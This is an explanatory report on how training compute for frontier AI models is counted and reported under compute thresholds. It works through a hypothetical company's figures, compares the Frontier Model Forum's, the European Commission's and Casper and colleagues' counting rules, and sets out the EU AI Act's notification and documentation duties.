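# Mandated reporting formats for the computing power used to train frontier AI

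## What is training compute, and what would a reporting format specify?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train an AI model. Since 2023 several governments have set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, while California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). The US federal government also used 10^26, in an executive order of October 2023 that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The companies that train the most capable models, which several laws call frontier developers, therefore have to know their totals, and some of them have to report them to an authority. It is much less settled how they should calculate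 the total and in what form they should report it.

### What happens in a training run

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer feeds the model some data, usually text, and compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A training run repeats this cycle over an enormous amount of data.

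Developers train a model in stages. Pre-training comes first and normally takes most of the operations. In this stage, the model works through a huge and varied collection of text and picks up general knowledge of language and the world. The result can be what the AI Act calls a general-purpose AI model, one able to perform a wide range of tasks. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Many developers also generate synthetic data, using one model to write material for training another, or the same one.

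Inference, which means running the finished model to answer users' questions, is usually left out of the training total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3×10^23 operations to train and takes 3×10^11 for one inference. A trillion inferences would therefore use as many operations as the training run, and popular models do reach that volume.

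Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of these operations, while a chip's speed is the number it performs per second, written FLOP/s. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's performance to the car's speed. Newspapers tend to confuse the two because they write the total as "FLOPs", which differs only in capitalization from "FLOPS", a common abbreviation for the speed.

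*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the scale with the Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip. At its peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, an A100 would perform 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. A run's utilisation is the share of peak speed it achieves, typically 20 to 60 per cent for large models. At 40 per cent utilisation, ten thousand A100s would need about three months to reach 10^25 FLOP.

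### Why governments picked it, and where it fails

Regulators worried about a dangerous model would like to know about it before release, and ideally before training begins. Training compute is appealing largely because it can be reported that early, whereas test results and user counts require a finished model. A company about to rent thousands of chips has already worked out how much computing it will buy.

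The figure also gives some indication of what the model will be able to do. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute spent on a model and its error in predicting text, and models with lower error tend to do better at practical tasks. Heim and Koessler base their case for compute thresholds on this correlation. They also argue that training compute is easy to calculate and hard to game, because using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model, whereas a developer might change a model's score on a particular test without changing much else. A cloud provider could confirm roughly how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design. A compute threshold would also spare small firms, because at the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations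 and about $70 million for 10^26.

Pistillo and colleagues also argue that abilities can appear without warning as models grow. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and the ability appeared rather suddenly at around 2×10^22 FLOP. If abilities can emerge this way, a model's size is a reason to examine it closely even when no test has yet shown anything alarming. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing marking, and that finer scoring would show steady progress. This objection matters less to a regulator, who will often care whether the model gets the whole task right.

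However, compute is a very indirect measure of danger. It correlates with prediction error, error with ability, and ability with danger, and Heim and Koessler themselves concede that none of these correlations is tight. Some worrying models are small. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, to search for poisons, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Better methods also keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Developers can also add ability after training, for example by letting a model make many attempts at a problem and keeping the best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) estimates that this might let a model match one trained with a hundred times more compute, and notes that existing thresholds ignore inference.

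A recent disclosure gives the objection some force. In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the state of the art, with less than 10^26 FLOP, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Days earlier David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The two statements need not conflict, since Sacks was speaking of leading models in general. But laboratories usually keep their totals secret, so outsiders have little means of checking either statement.

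How damaging this is depends on what the number is used for. Heim and Koessler want it only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, with tests of actual ability determining the safeguards. They compare it to the EU's rule that online platforms with 45 million monthly users must assess their risks. Ansari, far more sceptical of compute-based regulation, still accepts thresholds as a pre-screen. A crude measure can work for screening if the threshold is low enough to catch the models that matter, but it would be a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe.

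### The layers of a reporting regime

A legislature that writes "10^25 FLOP" into a statute has set the threshold for reporting. Before a regulator can receive a usable figure, someone must also decide at least five other things: how to count the operations, which fields a report must contain, what file format to use, how to submit the report and how to check it. The example of an invented company, Fennimore, illustrates how these fit together.

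Fennimore, a hypothetical company, pre-trains a model on 6,000 chips for 40 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and the run achieves 40 per cent utilisation, which gives 8.3×10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning adds 0.1×10^24, reinforcement learning 1.2×10^24, and generating synthetic data 0.9×10^24, for a total of 10.5×10^24. Fennimore's country requires a report at 10^25 FLOP, so whether the company has to file depends on which stages count. The total falls below the trigger if either reinforcement learning or synthetic data is excluded.

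That depends on the **counting rule**, which sets out what operations belong in the total and how a company may estimate them. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, which puts Fennimore at 8.3×10^24, with nothing to report. Heim also co-wrote a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that is also called *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). It recommends including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not the generation of reusable synthetic data, which puts Fennimore at 9.6×10^24, still under the threshold. A recital in the AI Act, one of the explanatory passages at the start, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Read literally, it puts the company over the threshold, at 1.05×10^25.

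Suppose that the broad rule applies and Fennimore must file. A bare total would tell the regulator very little, so the next decision is the **list of fields**. Erben and colleagues suggest that a notification should give the training time, the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the basic dimensions of the model. With a breakdown by stage added, Fennimore's entries might look like this:

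| Field | Fennimore's entry |
|---|---|
| Chips used in pre-training | 6,000, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Length of pre-training | 40 days |
| Utilisation | 40% |
| Parameters | 100 billion |
| Training text | 14 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) |
| Pre-training | 8.3×10^24 FLOP |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1×10^24 FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2×10^24 FLOP |
| Synthetic data generation | 0.9×10^24 FLOP |
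| Total under the broad rule | 1.05×10^25 FLOP |

If the regulator later drops synthetic data from the rule, it can use the breakdown to recalculate Fennimore's total without going back to the company. An existing document of this general type is the Model Documentation Form, which is attached to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The table excludes Fennimore's failed experiments and the computing that serves its customers. A compute allocation disclosure is a different kind of report, which shows how a company divides all its computing power among research, training and customers.

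The **file format** affects how easily officials and software can compare filings. Fennimore could type its entries into a letter and send a PDF, which a person can read. But an official with forty such letters has to copy the numbers out by hand, and one company will have written 1.05×10^25, another 10.5 yottaFLOP, and a third "just over the threshold". Software has more trouble, because text copied out of a PDF often loses its superscripts, which turns 10^25 into 1025. In a machine-readable format, each entry has a fixed name, unit and type, so a program can compare all forty filings without anyone interpreting the prose. Together, the fields, units, definitions and file structure make up a reporting format.

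A reporting format would also specify the **submission channel**: which office receives the filing, by what route, when, and who else may see it. Timing is difficult because Fennimore knows its planned chips and days before the run starts but its actual utilisation only afterwards. Erben and colleagues propose an initial notice once the company has committed its computing power, a fuller submission after training, and another when the model is final. The channel would need a way to link the three filings, such as a reference number for the model, so an email inbox would be a poor choice.

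Last, someone has to **check** the filing. An official can use the table to estimate Fennimore's total a second way. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for every token of training text, and 6 × 100 billion × 14 trillion comes to 8.4×10^24, close to the 8.3×10^24 from the chip records. A large gap would be a reason to ask questions. Agreement shows only that the filing is consistent with itself, since Fennimore supplied every number. Records from the company that rented out the chips would be better evidence, though Erben and colleagues doubt that the AI Act clearly gives regulators the power to get them.

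### Being covered, and handing over the number

These layers matter little without a reporting duty, which is a legal obligation to give information to an authority or the public. A compute threshold does not always create a duty to report compute.

Some laws use the compute figure only to determine which companies they cover. A company that calculates that it is over the threshold must then meet other requirements, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting serious incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Laws of this type can operate without an official ever seeing a FLOP count. Other laws require the company to record or supply the figure itself. Erben and colleagues read the AI Act as requiring a provider to notify the Commission when a model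 crosses the threshold and to document the compute used to train it.

The difference affects how good the number has to be. With a gate, accuracy matters only near the threshold. Companies at 5×10^26 and 5×10^27 both clear 10^26 and have the same duties. But accuracy matters a great deal for Fennimore, because its three possible totals fall on both sides of the threshold. A gate also leaves the regulator unable to tell whether a company that files nothing is under the threshold, used a counting rule that gives a low total, or never did the sum. Once companies have to submit the figure, every filing needs the same definitions and units, or the regulator cannot rank the models, add up their compute or follow the trend from year to year.

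Agreeing on a threshold would not settle the reporting format. The European and American thresholds now differ by a factor of ten. Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26, while Anthropic, which had supported California's 10^26 as a starting point, has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. Either change alone would make the thresholds match, but Fennimore would still not know whether to count its synthetic data, which fields to fill in, or whether to send a spreadsheet or a letter. Heim and Koessler, Pistillo and colleagues, and Erben and colleagues disagree about what belongs in the total, but all three report that there is no standard method of measuring it.

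## How is training compute counted, and why can two honest companies report different totals?

Developers can estimate training compute in two standard ways. The first multiplies the model's size by the amount of text used to train it. The second multiplies the number of chips by how long and how fast they ran. For a simple model, both methods should give about the same answer. Honest companies can still report very different totals because they must also decide which operations to count, and the published rules differ on this.

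### Counting from the model

The rule of thumb in the Fennimore example, six operations per parameter per token, comes from counting the operations used to train a model on a single token. A model's parameters are arranged in layers. At each layer, the computer multiplies each of its parameters by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. One trip through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces a prediction of the next token.

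The computer then has to work out how to change each parameter so as to reduce the error. It does this in a backward pass, which starts from the error and goes back through the layers. Each layer needs two calculations here. One finds how the error depends on the layer's own parameters, and the other finds how it depends on the numbers that came into the layer, which the layer before needs for its own correction. Each takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass costs 4 FLOP per parameter. Changing the parameters takes some arithmetic too, but developers do it once for a large batch of tokens, so it hardly affects the total. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that tracks the growth of AI, sets out the derivation. For a "dense" model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the result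 is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token counts each time the model processes it during training. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which include an annex on estimating compute, give the example of a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens.

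A developer using this formula can get a total that is off by a factor of two. Chips usually perform a multiplication and the following addition as a single instruction, so some measuring software counts the pair as one operation. Chip makers count it as two when they advertise peak speeds, and Epoch AI also counts two. A company that took its total from software that counts the pair as one would report half the total a competitor would report for an identical model.

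The formula also leaves out most of the work of comparing tokens with each other, a step known as attention, which grows with the length of the input. The European Commission treats this work as negligible when the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input, a test that any billion-parameter model passes easily. This looks like a mistake, because the 2020 scaling-laws paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which the Commission cites, uses the width of the model's layers, a number in the thousands, instead of the number of parameters. A model with layers 16,000 numbers wide would fail the paper's test on inputs of a million tokens, and the formula would seriously undercount the compute used to train on them.

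### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

Training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds the results. The chip count and the duration come directly from the company's records, but the other two numbers need more care.

A chip's data sheet lists several peak speeds, because the chip works faster on less precise numbers and manufacturers also advertise a higher figure for calculations that let it skip zeros. The Commission uses 989 trillion FLOP/s for Nvidia's H100, the figure for 16-bit numbers without skipping. Someone who uses a different line of the data sheet can be off by a factor of two or more. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind the group's database of models, gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language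 model trained for a week on one chip. MedBERT's developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's fast matrix units, and that alone leaves a fourfold uncertainty.

Utilisation varies from run to run. Epoch AI puts it at 30 to 50 per cent for large training runs, but in a more recent analysis covering models trained on Nvidia's H800, it assumes 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training. For its own database, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model where it can, because a hardware estimate usually involves guessing the utilisation.

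Companies know more about their own runs than Epoch AI does, but "utilisation" has more than one meaning. Engineers often quote model FLOP utilisation, which is the number of operations the model needed divided by the number the chips could have done at peak speed. A chip-time estimate that uses this percentage reproduces the count from the model, so it does little to check that count. Monitoring software often reports the share of time in which a chip was doing anything at all, which can be much higher. The Commission asks for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" (a GPU is the usual type of AI chip), which could mean either.

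### One run on both sides of 10^26

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 7×10^11 parameters on 2×10^13 tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the training run takes 8.4×10^25 FLOP. If the developer uses 30,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, the chips together deliver about 1.19×10^19 FLOP/s, and the run lasts about 82 days.

A developer who leaves out utilisation and multiplies by peak speed gets 2.1×10^26 FLOP, two and a half times as much. The total also changes if the developer counts recomputation. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them during the backward pass. Recalculating all of them adds one more forward pass, which raises the count from 6 FLOP per parameter per token to 8.

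| How the developer counts | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| From the model | 6 × 7×10^11 × 2×10^13 | 8.4×10^25 FLOP |
| From the chips, at 40% utilisation | 30,000 × 82 days × 989×10^12 × 0.4 | 8.4×10^25 FLOP |
| From the model, with a full recomputed forward pass | 8 × 7×10^11 × 2×10^13 | 1.12×10^26 FLOP |
| From the chips, at peak speed | 30,000 × 82 days × 989×10^12 | 2.1×10^26 FLOP |

Every row describes the same training run, but in California or New York the developer would be under the threshold in two rows and over it in the other two. Recomputation can also enter the total through the utilisation figure. If this run recomputed every forward pass, its chips ran at 40 per cent of peak counting only the operations the model needed, and at 53 per cent counting every operation they performed. Using 53 per cent in the hardware formula gives 1.12×10^26, which includes recomputation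 even if nobody decided to count it.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design instead of a dense one. Each layer contains separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to a few of them. The other experts are not used for that token, so the operation count depends on the active parameters, and Epoch AI counts only those.

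EngGPT2, an Italian model, shows what happens when someone uses the wrong number. It has 64 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, so about 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters are active. It read 2.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives 4.5×10^22 FLOP with active parameters and 2.4×10^23 with all of them. These fall on opposite sides of 10^23, the level above which the Commission generally considers a language model to be a general-purpose AI model. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, used the hardware method and got 5.7×10^22, reasonably close to the active-parameter figure. They had measured utilisation at 21 per cent in pre-training and 8 per cent in a later stage. At peak speed, the same 250,000 hours of chip time would have come to 2.8×10^23. (They classed the model as general-purpose anyway, which the Commission's guidelines allow for an unusually capable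 model below the line.)

The Commission changed its wording on which parameters to count. In a consultation draft of April 2025, the AI Office (2025), its department for AI, told developers to use the parameters "active per forward pass". The final annex uses the total number of parameters but restricts the formula to "some dense large language models", for which the total is correct. A mixture-of-experts developer must use a more general instruction, to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which also leads to active parameters. The draft was clearer, because a developer in a hurry could easily put the total into the final annex's formula.

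### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training material, which adds operations that the factor of six does not cover. *sGPO* (2026), a paper on making this kind of training more efficient, counts the operations per parameter for each generated token. Generating the token takes a forward pass, or 2 FLOP. Many methods also run the token through a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, to keep the new version from drifting too far, which takes another 2. Updating the model takes the usual 6. The total is 10, but the paper uses 12 in its comparisons to allow for overheads. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts 8, for generating and updating without a reference model.

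*Planner-R1* (2025) counts only the 6 FLOP per parameter per token used for the update. Its training software did not record the operations for generating text or running the reference model, so the researchers left them out and disclosed the omission. They expected generation to take the same order of magnitude of compute as the update. A company using similar software could undercount in the same way, and nobody would notice unless it disclosed this too. For a model with 7×10^11 parameters that generates 10^12 tokens during reinforcement learning, the stage comes to 4.2×10^24 FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 7×10^24 at 10, which includes generation and the reference model.

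The hardware method can also be inaccurate for reinforcement learning, because generating text leaves chips idle more than ordinary training does. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for this stage. A developer who applied a 40 per cent figure from pre-training to a stage that ran at 10 per cent would overstate that stage's compute fourfold.

*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a model for legal and other professional work, shows how one developer handled these problems under the Commission's annex. The developer calculated the compute for each stage separately, using that stage's chip count, duration and utilisation. The total was 4.6×10^23 FLOP, about 44 per cent of it from reinforcement learning. This includes the compute of 32 chips that ran another AI model to grade the answers. The Commission lets developers leave out the compute for *training* such a grading model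 but does not mention the compute for *running* one. Counting it seems the natural reading, since the grades shape the final model, and here it added about 6 per cent.

The total depends heavily on the utilisation figures. With a uniform 30 per cent, which the report describes as conservative, it would have been less than half as large, and at peak speed it would have been 7.1×10^23. The developer estimated utilisation from runs of a smaller model, which gave 35 per cent, give or take 16.5 points, for one stage of reinforcement learning and 85 per cent for the stage most like pre-training. Epoch AI considers anything above 75 per cent very unlikely even on a single chip, so the 85 per cent may well be the share of time the chips were busy. Thomson's legal position is the same in every version, because all the totals are far below the 10^25 threshold, but a company close to the threshold could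 fall on either side of it depending on the utilisation figure used.

### Three sets of counting rules

The methods give a number once someone has decided what to count. Three documents try to settle that.

The oldest is the Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief published in May 2024 by an industry body of leading AI developers. It has seven principles:

1. Count all operations equally, whatever the precision of the numbers.
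2. Choose the estimation method to suit the circumstances.
3. Leave out recomputation.
4. Leave out versions and branches of the model that the developer discarded.
5. Treat several models as one only if the developer trained them together, at least in part.
6. Accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent.
7. If several variants of one base model exceed a threshold, report only the best of them in each period, for example every six months.

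The second principle is odd because the brief allows approximations of 5 per cent but accepts two methods whose totals differ by 150 per cent for the 82-day run. The Forum describes the hardware method as chip-days multiplied by peak speed, with no mention of utilisation, which gives 2.1×10^26. The model-based count gives 8.4×10^25. The Forum does call the model-based count more precise and suggests the hardware figure for first assessments. The hardware figure works well enough as an upper bound, since a developer whose peak-speed total is below the threshold need not calculate further, but it would be a bad number to report.

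The Commission's longer annex starts from the general rule that developers should count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", and in particular anything that directly updates the parameters. This total, which the AI Act calls cumulative, applies to the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. For models below that threshold, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. It is not obvious whether text generation during reinforcement learning meets this narrower definition.

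The annex then lists what a developer may leave out: recomputation, testing the finished model, research that contributes only to staff knowledge, training grading models, training a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from, and generating publicly accessible synthetic data. The Commission accepts any estimation method as long as, in the developer's best judgement, the true total is within 30 per cent of the reported figure. Developers should document their assumptions.

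*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a stricter approach, in which a developer counts all the money and compute it spent on the project. The only exemptions are for free resources that others have already released openly and for work done purely to reduce risks to society. Developers may estimate figures they can't determine exactly, but they should file an itemised report that an auditor can follow. The paper also recommends that laws set separate thresholds for cost and compute, because a developer can reduce one by increasing the other. Generating data with a model, for example, costs less than paying people to write it but takes a lot of compute. Regulators should update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly.

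| | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | All operations count equally | All operations count equally | Not addressed |
| Recomputation | Leave out | May leave out | Count |
| Discarded branches | Leave out | Not named; may leave out experiments that only taught the staff something | Count |
| Synthetic data | Not addressed | Count if private, including rejected samples; may leave out if public | Count, unless others released it openly |
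| Distillation (learning from a parent model) | Not addressed | May leave out the parent's training | Count the parent's training, unless others released the parent openly |
| Composite systems | Count as one model only if trained together | Count all models whose weights the developer merged; systems of separate models not addressed | Count everything the project spent |
| Tolerated error | Approximations under 5% in total | 30% of the reported estimate | Reasonable estimates; no figure |

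### Why the rules differ

There is no open dispute about precision. The Forum argues that the number of operations drives a model's abilities, whatever numerical format they use, though it accepts that the chips' workload differs. Counting operations equally at every precision means that a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which chips can process about twice as fast, will reach a threshold in roughly half the time on the same hardware.

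The documents differ more sharply on recomputation. The Forum would exclude it because it only saves memory and doesn't change the resulting model. Casper and colleagues object that such exclusions let developers hide work. They would count even multiplications by zero, because the hardware performs them. The Forum has the better argument. Two identical models should have the same training compute, even if one company had less memory. Excluding recomputation also leaves limited room for abuse, since recomputing the whole forward pass once adds only a third to the total.

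Discarded branches can matter much more. Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model, using 2×10^25 FLOP on each, and releases the best. The Forum would count 2×10^25, because nothing from the other four went into the final model. Casper and colleagues would count 10^26, because choosing among versions is part of how the developer got a good one. The Commission's position is unclear. It lets developers leave out experiments that only informed their staff, and the four unreleased versions look like such experiments. But if a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic data and keeps the best 10, the Commission wants all 100 counted, because the selection required all of them. The same reasoning would apply to the five versions.

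Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. The Forum measures the compute that went into one model, which should be the better guide to what that model can do. Five attempts at 2×10^25 will not normally produce a model as capable as a single run at 10^26. Casper and colleagues measure the compute the whole project consumed, which better indicates the developer's resources and is harder to manipulate by moving work from one category to another.

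A developer might use synthetic data for such manipulation. Under the Commission's annex, Fennimore has to count its synthetic data, which puts it just over 10^25. But the Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, even if the developer published the data itself, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. Fennimore could therefore get back under the threshold by posting its dataset online. Casper and colleagues foresaw this problem for open resources in general, and suggest still counting anything that the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example in the previous six months.

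Distillation leaves the largest gap. A smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one and gains much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct costs of under $6 million for its model DeepSeek-V3. According to Casper and colleagues, V3 learned a good deal from another DeepSeek model, R1, whose development costs the company left out of that figure and did not publish.

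Suppose the 82-day model writes 10^13 tokens of text and the developer trains a new model with 10^11 parameters on them. Training the new model takes 6×10^24 FLOP. Writing the text takes another 1.4×10^25, at 2 FLOP per token for each of the 82-day model's parameters. Training the 82-day model took 8.4×10^25. A developer who counts only the new model's training reports 6×10^24, and the Forum's brief doesn't rule that out. The Commission would apparently include the writing, since the data is private, for a total of 2×10^25. Casper and colleagues would also count the 82-day model's training, for a total of 1.04×10^26. The first total is below the European threshold, the second is above it, and the third is above the American thresholds as well.

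The Commission gives no reason for leaving out the parent's training. Perhaps it assumed that a parent above the threshold would have duties of its own, though a developer might never put the parent on the market. Counting the parent in full has drawbacks too. A developer that distils ten small models from one parent would add 8.4×10^25 to each model's total, and the totals would then be a poor guide to any particular model.

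Totals also depend on whether developers who build on someone else's model count the compute used to train it. Thomson started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open Chinese model, and its figure of 4.6×10^23 FLOP covers only the additional training. Casper and colleagues would accept this, because Qwen is free to everyone and tracing the compute used for open models is often impractical. The Commission's annex tells developers to include the compute used to produce any existing weights they start from, although the guidelines also have separate rules for companies that modify other people's models.

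It can be unclear where one model ends and another begins. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9×10^24 FLOP, then makes a chat version and a coding version from it, using another 0.6×10^24 FLOP for each. Under the Forum's brief, these are two variants with 9.6×10^24 FLOP each. The Commission treats everything a developer does after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If that means adding the compute for both versions to the base model's, the total is 1.02×10^25 FLOP and the model is over the threshold. The annex does not settle whether to add them.

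### What the error margins cover

The Forum's 5 per cent limit applies to shortcuts in the arithmetic, such as ignoring the routing component in a mixture-of-experts model, while the Commission's 30 per cent margin applies to the whole estimate. The AI Office's draft had a 5 per cent rule similar to the Forum's. The Commission replaced it with the wider margin in the final annex, explaining that developers may have to estimate before training is complete. Casper and colleagues leave the size of the margin to regulators.

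A 30 per cent margin of error is realistic for a forecast but wide near a threshold. An estimate of 8×10^24 FLOP is within the margin even if the true figure is 1.04×10^25. The Commission also asks for the total to two significant figures, so a notification of 1.1×10^25 will look much more exact than it is.

The margin does not cover differences in what companies choose to count. A company that leaves out recomputation and reports 8.4×10^25 is following the annex, while one that reports 1.12×10^26 for the same run has counted more than it needed to. Both may have measured perfectly, but a regulator who sees only the totals cannot tell that the models are identical. The itemised report that Casper and colleagues propose would solve this, much as Fennimore's breakdown by stage did for synthetic data. The Commission asks only for the total and a description of the method, so developers can choose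 whether to report the amount for each stage.

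## What does the European Union require?

The EU's AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose AI models to keep a record of how much compute they used in training. They have to give the figure to the authorities only if a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP or the Commission's AI Office asks for it. The Act also lets the Commission decide how companies must calculate the figure, but the Commission does not appear to have used that power. A voluntary code includes a standard form with fields for compute, training time and energy.

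These duties fall on "providers", the Act's word for companies that develop a model and put it on the European market. They apply wherever the company is based, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the Future of Life Institute. American and Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe have the same duties as European ones.

### What happens at 10^25 FLOP

Article 51 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) creates a class of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to test, the Act presumes that any model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP has such abilities. Providers of these models have extra duties under Article 55, such as testing for dangerous abilities, reducing the risks they find, reporting serious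 incidents and protecting the model from theft.

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Fennimore, the invented company with a total of 1.05×10^25 FLOP under the broad counting rule, would have to notify once the computing power it planned to use for pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data added up to more than the threshold. This could be months before the model was finished.

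The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The Act doesn't specify fields or a file format, so Fennimore could send a letter. In its guidelines, the Commission asks only for the total computing power and a description of the method.

Fennimore could also argue, in the same notification, that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The criteria, in Annex XIII, include the number of parameters, the number of business users and the training compute, which the Commission may infer from the cost, duration or energy use of the training run. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, so the public should eventually learn that Fennimore's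 model is on it, though the compute figure can stay confidential.

### The record that providers must keep

Article 53 also applies to general-purpose models below the threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, providers must draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities "upon request". This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to document older ones.

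Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the documentation, which include the computing resources used for training, the training time, and the model's energy consumption. A provider that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources. The annex mentions the number of FLOP only as an example of how to express those resources, so a provider could perhaps argue that a record of chip-hours is enough.

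Developers of open models do not have to keep this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. To qualify for the exemption, they must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, architecture and usage information. An open model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP may therefore have no compute record that an official could ask for, though its developer would still need a rough total of the compute used to know that the model was under the systemic-risk threshold.

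Annex XI does not explain how to calculate any of these figures. Article 53(5) allows the Commission to do so through delegated acts, which are binding rules it writes under powers granted in a law. These acts may set out "measurement and calculation methodologies" for compute and energy, with the aim of "comparable and verifiable documentation". The Commission could use such an act to make its compute annex, or a better version of it, a counting rule that every provider had to follow.

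The Commission appears not to have adopted a delegated act by early December 2026. Its Article 53 page lists the non-binding guidelines as a related resource but lists no delegated act. The Commission can still adopt one, because its power to do so runs for five years from August 2024 and extends automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, objects. Both institutions normally have three months to object to each delegated act, so an act adopted now would probably not take effect before March 2027.

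Even then, the EU might not have a reporting format. Article 53(5) covers methods of measurement, which would settle whether Fennimore counts its synthetic data. Article 53(6) lets the Commission amend Annex XI as technology develops, and it could perhaps use this to require a breakdown by training stage. But Article 53 makes the documentation available only on request. Requiring every provider to file regularly would probably take a new law.

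### The Model Documentation Form

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts, contains the most detailed set of compute fields. Signatories commit to recording all the information listed in its *Model Documentation Form*, but they don't have to use the form itself.

The form has separate tick boxes for three audiences: the AI Office, national authorities, and "downstream providers", which are companies that build products on the model. Downstream providers get none of the compute, time or energy fields. The AI Office and the national authorities get the following:

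| Field | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Calendar days, and chip-days for each type of chip, to at least one significant figure | One of four ranges, from under a month to over six months |
| Training compute | Total to at least two significant figures, such as 2.4×10^25 FLOP | Order of magnitude, such as 10^24 FLOP |
| Method for the compute figure | Description | Same description |
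| Training energy | Megawatt-hours to at least two significant figures, or "N/A" if a supplier has not provided essential data | Same figure |
| Method for the energy figure | Description of about 100 words | Same description |
| Inference compute on a benchmark task | FLOP to at least two significant figures | Same figure |
| Benchmark task and hardware | Description, such as generating 100,000 tokens on 64 Nvidia A100s | Same description |

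Signatories must complete the documentation before they put the model on the European market and keep it for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Downstream providers should receive the information meant for them within 14 days of asking. National authorities must request documentation through the AI Office, which sets a deadline in each request. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only the items strictly necessary for the authority's work at the time. To compare training compute across the industry, the AI Office would have to write to every company and justify asking for the figure. By contrast, signatories with a systemic-risk model must send the AI Office a safety report before release, whether or not it asks.

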